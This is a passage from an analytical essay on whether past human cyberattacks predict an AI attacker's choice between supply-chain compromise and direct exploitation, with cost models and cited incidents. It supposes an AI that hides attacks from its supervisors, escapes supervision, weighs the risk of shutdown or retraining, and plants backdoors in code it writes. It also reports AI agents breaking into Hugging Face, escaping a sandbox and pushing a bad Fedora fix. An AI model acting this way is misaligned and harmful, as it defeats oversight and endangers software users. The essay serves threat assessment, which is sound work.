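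Of these tests, only the GPT-6 Astra experiment varied the instructions and counted attacks on suppliers. In that simulation, an instruction prohibiting internet access reduced such attacks by a factor of 30, with the same model and kind of task.

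## Can human attackers' choices predict an AI attacker's?

AI systems have rarely had a free choice of route, so forecasts of what they would do rely largely on the human record. The inference runs as follows:

1. Human attackers who could use either route have mostly exploited flaws directly.
2. A capable AI attacker would have similar options and face similar costs.
3. Therefore, a capable AI attacker would mostly exploit flaws directly.

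*Modelling large scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems*, a project from a 2023 research fellowship, relies on something like the second premise. It treats state-linked groups as a model for attacks by advanced AI, with SolarWinds as a main example. It assumes an AI with roughly human skills and leaves out defenders who use AI.

### How strong is the first premise?

The record better supports a weaker premise, that attackers who can compromise a supplier usually choose another method. APT29, Sandworm and APT41 all knew how to do it but used other methods in most of their known operations. However, those methods were often phishing or password guessing rather than direct exploitation, and three groups are a small sample.

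"Mostly" also counts every operation equally. APT29 and Sandworm went through suppliers for SolarWinds and NotPetya, which were among their most far-reaching attacks. An AI that behaved exactly like these groups would usually avoid suppliers, but its most damaging attack might go through one.

### What would differ for an AI?

Human attackers' choices predict an AI attacker's well only if the two have similar aims, beliefs and options, and each option takes similar resources. When people direct the AI, as the Chinese operators directed Claude in 2025, the aims are still human and the main change is in the resources each option takes. An AI acting on its own aims would differ from human attackers in more ways.

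The clearest difference between human and AI attackers is labour. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate that AI agents could hack some websites for about $10 an attempt, roughly an eighth of the cost of human experts. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that attackers who hand control to an AI need far less human supervision, which matters most when many targets become available at once.

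The fellowship project converts labour into calendar time by dividing the hours of human work by the number of AI copies, their speed relative to a person, and the fraction of their actions that go into the attack. The fraction matters because an AI under supervision has to hide the attack among its ordinary work. The project guesses that SolarWinds took 64,000 hours, based on 200 people working full time for eight weeks. A hundred copies working five times as fast as people, with 1% of their actions going into the attack, would need 12,800 hours, or about a year and a half. If they escaped supervision and did nothing else, they would need just over five days.

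However, much of the time a supply-chain compromise takes is spent waiting. The SolarWinds attackers had to wait for the company to release its updates, and the XZ Utils attacker had to wait for a maintainer to trust a stranger. Extra copies of an AI would not shorten those waits by much.

An AI may have less time to wait than a spy agency, even though it draws no salary and does not get bored. The XZ Utils operation took 29 months, while OpenAI followed GPT-5.6 Sol with two newer models within months. An AI has no guarantee that its successor will share its aims.

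The scenarios about future AI in *GPT 2030 and Catastrophic Drives* suggest that an AI's choice between direct exploitation and supply-chain compromise would depend on how soon it expected people to stop it. In one, an AI expects people to shut it down, so its copies produce large numbers of zero-days within a week. In another, an AI under no such pressure hides a backdoor in the household robots it designs and waits until hundreds of millions are in use. The essay describes both scenarios as too specific to be likely.

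Human criminals fear prison more than human spies do, so an AI's lack of that fear sets it apart more from criminals than from spies. Sandworm, for example, kept attacking after the US indicted members of the group in 2020. But an AI may have more to lose from being discovered than a spy does. A spy whose operation fails usually keeps their job, whereas developers could shut down or retrain the AI, ending all its plans at once.

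An AI attacker's aims might also change what counts as yield. Most of the 1.6 million PCs infected through CCleaner were useless to the attackers, but an AI that wanted broad, lasting access might value them. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 408*, describes an undocumented remote connection that a Chinese manufacturer had built into its robot dogs. Anyone with the right key could use it to reach every dog on the network. Clark called this the kind of thing a superintelligence "would want to exploit".

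An AI that wanted computing power would have less use for a million hacked PCs. Engineers consulted for *GPT 2030 and Catastrophic Drives* estimated that a large AI would run about 1,000 times less efficiently on hacked consumer machines than on specialised hardware. Breaking into a few data centres would serve it better, and with so few targets it could be as selective as a human spy.

Beliefs are the hardest to compare. AI models learn about hacking largely from what people have written, so they may copy human methods even where the effort and risks are different for an AI. The agent with false identities in AISI's July 2026 exercise may have done this. But people write far more about one spectacular supplier attack than about a thousand break-ins through unpatched servers, so a model that imitates what it has read could attack through suppliers more often than people do.

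### An attacker who already works for the supplier

AI models already write much of the code that software companies ship. An AI attacker might not need to break into a company to tamper with its product, because the company would have already given it access to the code. The closest human parallel is Jia Tan at XZ Utils, who had to earn that access.

This option fits neither route neatly. If an AI deliberately wrote a flaw into a product and later used it against customers, nobody would have attacked the supplier, so the case would fail ENISA's test. Investigators would probably record it as direct exploitation of an ordinary programming mistake.

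Several authors worry about this position inside the supply chain. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that handing AI research to AI agents could compromise the AI supply chain. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* considers widely used AI systems that are secretly loyal to a person or group.

Dave Banerjee, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a scenario set in 2028, when a few coding agents write about 95% of new code at leading American technology companies. In it, Chinese operatives tamper with one agent's training data so that it adds subtle flaws to American software. They then exploit those flaws instead of spending years hunting for existing ones one by one.

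The attackers in this scenario are people, and Banerjee doubts that they would succeed. A backdoor that activated in all American code would probably show up in testing before release. One that activated only on an obscure phrase would be easier to hide but would affect little software. An AI acting for itself would face the same tradeoff between reach and secrecy, and would also have to get the flaws it inserted past code reviewers.

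### Why cheap patience could favour suppliers

A long infiltration is expensive mainly because skilled people spend years on it. An AI could gradually make friendly contributions to hundreds of projects at once and exploit whichever accepted it first.

TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an AI agent called Kai Gritun that offered more than 100 code contributions to open-source projects in two weeks in early 2026. Its profile did not disclose that it was an AI, and maintainers accepted some of the contributions. TechNadu compares this to how the XZ Utils attacker gained trust, but much faster, although a record of useful fixes is not itself an attack.

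In a May 2026 case, an AI agent used the account of a contributor to Fedora, a version of Linux. The contributor said somebody had compromised the account. It's FOSS reports that the agent submitted an incorrect fix to the installer and kept answering a maintainer's objections until the maintainer gave in. Two related changes went out in a release on 26 May, and the project removed them on 2 June, according to The Context (2026). One person found the problem by rechecking the agent's contributions one by one.

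The main reply is that trust becomes harder to earn when anyone can imitate a helpful stranger. *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs* (ezyang, 2026) reports that some projects have responded to a flood of AI contributions by refusing all outside code, while others ban suspicious contributors quickly. If any newcomer can produce a hundred good fixes, those fixes no longer show that the newcomer is trustworthy.

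Running many infiltrations also raises the chance that at least one is exposed. If an AI ran 50, each with an independent 5% chance of exposure in a year, the chance of at least one being exposed that year would be 92% (1 − 0.95^50). Copies of one model may write and behave alike, so investigators who found one infiltration could look for others like it.

### Why cheap flaws could favour direct exploitation

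Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years as a professional vulnerability researcher, argues in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that a shortage of expert attention has protected most software. The best specialists worked on browsers and phones, where exploits were worth most, and left routers, printers and databases alone. AI removes most of that shortage, so attackers can "aim at everything". As evidence, Ptacek cites the 500 validated high-severity flaws that Anthropic's researchers found using Claude Opus 4.6.

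*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes a similar argument about fixed costs. Developing an exploit takes about the same work however many organisations use the software, so human attackers concentrate on popular products. AI reduces that work, which makes obscure software worth attacking too. This also weakens the economic case for going through suppliers, because attackers have less need to spread one large cost over many customers when they can attack each one cheaply.

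AI may also remove the wait for a new exploit. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Adkins, Evron and Schneier, 2025) suggests that attackers could look for flaws during an operation instead of months beforehand. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face used a new zero-day because it inferred that the company might have the answers to its test.

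Unit 42 expects advanced models to increase the risk from zero-days and known flaws. *Cybersecurity risks from frontier AI models*, by PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt advanced AI development, warns of a virus that would use many zero-days at once.

Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, expects software flaws to cause most incidents in the near future, as they did in the early 2000s, when worms spread across the internet. Healey counts SolarWinds, a supply-chain compromise, among the attacks that reach many victims at once, so this forecast does not imply that attackers will stop targeting suppliers. Healey also expects long espionage operations against determined defenders to stay difficult, even with AI.

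One of Ptacek's more cautious colleagues thought layered defences would keep exploits hard to build even after AI made flaws easy to find. That objection is weaker now that GPT-6 Astra has broken out of a browser's sandbox. Another pointed out that many advanced techniques have never been written down, so AI may not learn them. That gap could still protect a few very well-defended targets.

### The cost example with AI prices

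The earlier worked example compared four methods by cost per usable victim. The table below keeps the same yields and chances of success but changes the prices. Cheaper labour reduces every cost except the zero-day's purchase price and the loss from replacing it. Cheaper flaws reduce those two costs, as well as the preparation cost and expected loss for a known flaw.

| Method | Original | Labour ten times cheaper | Flaws ten times cheaper | Both |
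|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaw | $5,000 | $500 | $4,250 | $500 |
| Bought zero-day | $6,250 | $4,000 | $2,875 | $625 |
| Token theft | $8,000 | $800 | $8,000 | $800 |
| Long infiltration | $100,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |

The ranking of attack methods by cost depends on whether the price of labour or the price of flaws falls faster. If only labour gets cheaper, token theft, a fast form of supply-chain compromise, becomes cheaper than a bought zero-day, which is one kind of direct exploitation. If only flaws get cheaper, the zero-day becomes the cheapest method. If both prices fall tenfold, every method costs a tenth as much and the original order is unchanged.

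The long infiltration starts at 16 times the cost of the zero-day, and cheaper labour cuts that to 2.5 times. For the two to cost the same, labour would have to become 26 times cheaper than at the start while the zero-day's price did not change. If that price also fell to a tenth, labour would have to become 260 times cheaper.

Cheaper labour reduces the cost of both attacks by the same proportion, so it never makes the infiltration a better choice than the known flaw. The infiltration would be the better choice only if organisations patched so well that the known flaw gave the attacker fewer than 1.5 victims instead of 30.

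An AI attacker that finds software flaws itself is probably closest to the last column. Healey cites a test in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview built eight exploits from known flaws for well under $20,000, or less than $2,500 each. A criminal who uses AI for labour but still buys zero-days at published prices is closer to the second column.

None of these columns includes the AI's own loss from being discovered. Suppose that loss is worth $10 million to the AI, labour is ten times cheaper, and either operation has a 50% chance of discovery. The bought zero-day then costs $129,000 per victim and the infiltration $135,000. The infiltration would become cheaper if its chance of discovery fell below about 48%. For an AI with this much to lose, the chance of discovery would matter far more than wages or exploit prices.

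Past human attacks don't show whether supply-chain compromise or direct exploitation is harder to detect, because spies have gone unnoticed for long periods using each. At a cost of more than $100,000 per victim, the AI might also decide not to attack at all.

### Defenders have AI too

Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the company's engineers, using OpenAI's models, found hundreds of bugs in one week and proposed 64 fixes across 19 open-source projects. But people still have to check and install fixes. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) therefore focuses on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws they find.

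Organisations have so far been slow to patch. Healey reports that the gap between a flaw's disclosure and its first confirmed exploitation has shrunk from ten months to three hours in five years, while organisations take 243 days on average to patch. Verizon's shorter figure of 43 days covers only flaws on CISA's list. Rob Joyce, a former White House cyber adviser, warned that finding flaws is only part of the problem (TechCentral.ie, *Former US cyber official says AI-powered vulnerability detection will make things worse*, 2025). Poorly maintained software may stay exposed however many flaws AI finds.

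If patching does catch up, direct exploitation will become less attractive, but attackers won't necessarily move to suppliers. Security Boulevard's *The Arms Race Is Already Over* (2026) argues that rational attackers leave any area where competition has reduced their returns. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, expects them to turn to deceiving users, stealing credentials and manipulating the AI systems that defenders rely on.

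Fast detection of poisoned packages has already made the quickest supply-chain attacks less productive. If quicker removal cut the number of victims from 20 to five, the cost of token theft in the last column would rise from $800 to $3,200, more than six times the cost of the known flaw. But the faulty Fedora code lasted a week, and npm's scanner has let through a known worm.

These defences also conflict. An organisation that waits three days before installing an update is safer from a tampered release but stays exposed to any flaw the update fixes. Waiting becomes more dangerous when there are only hours between disclosure and exploitation. But a company that installs every update immediately gives an attacker inside a supplier the quickest route into its systems.

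### Which conclusions carry over to AI?

The conclusions most likely to hold for AI attackers are those that depend on the targets rather than on who attacks them. As long as many organisations leave known flaws unpatched for months, those flaws will be an easy way in for any attacker. A tampered update will still reach machines that an outsider cannot reach directly. A two-year infiltration will still be too slow for an attacker with a short deadline.

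Conclusions about how often attackers use each route are much less certain. Mandiant's six-to-one ratio of exploits to third-party compromises in 2025 reflects human wages, skills and aims, as well as Mandiant's mix of clients. Long infiltrations may be rare only because few attacking organisations can pay for them. An AI whose labour is cheap could attempt more of them, even if it still used known flaws for most attacks.

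The small yields of past supplier attacks may not predict an AI attacker's either. If the SolarWinds attackers entered fewer than 100 customers through Orion because they lacked operators, an AI with thousands of copies could have entered many more, but if they held back to avoid discovery, an AI with more to lose from being discovered might have entered even fewer.

The human record is least useful for predicting the choices of an AI that already writes a supplier's code, because human attackers have rarely started from that position.
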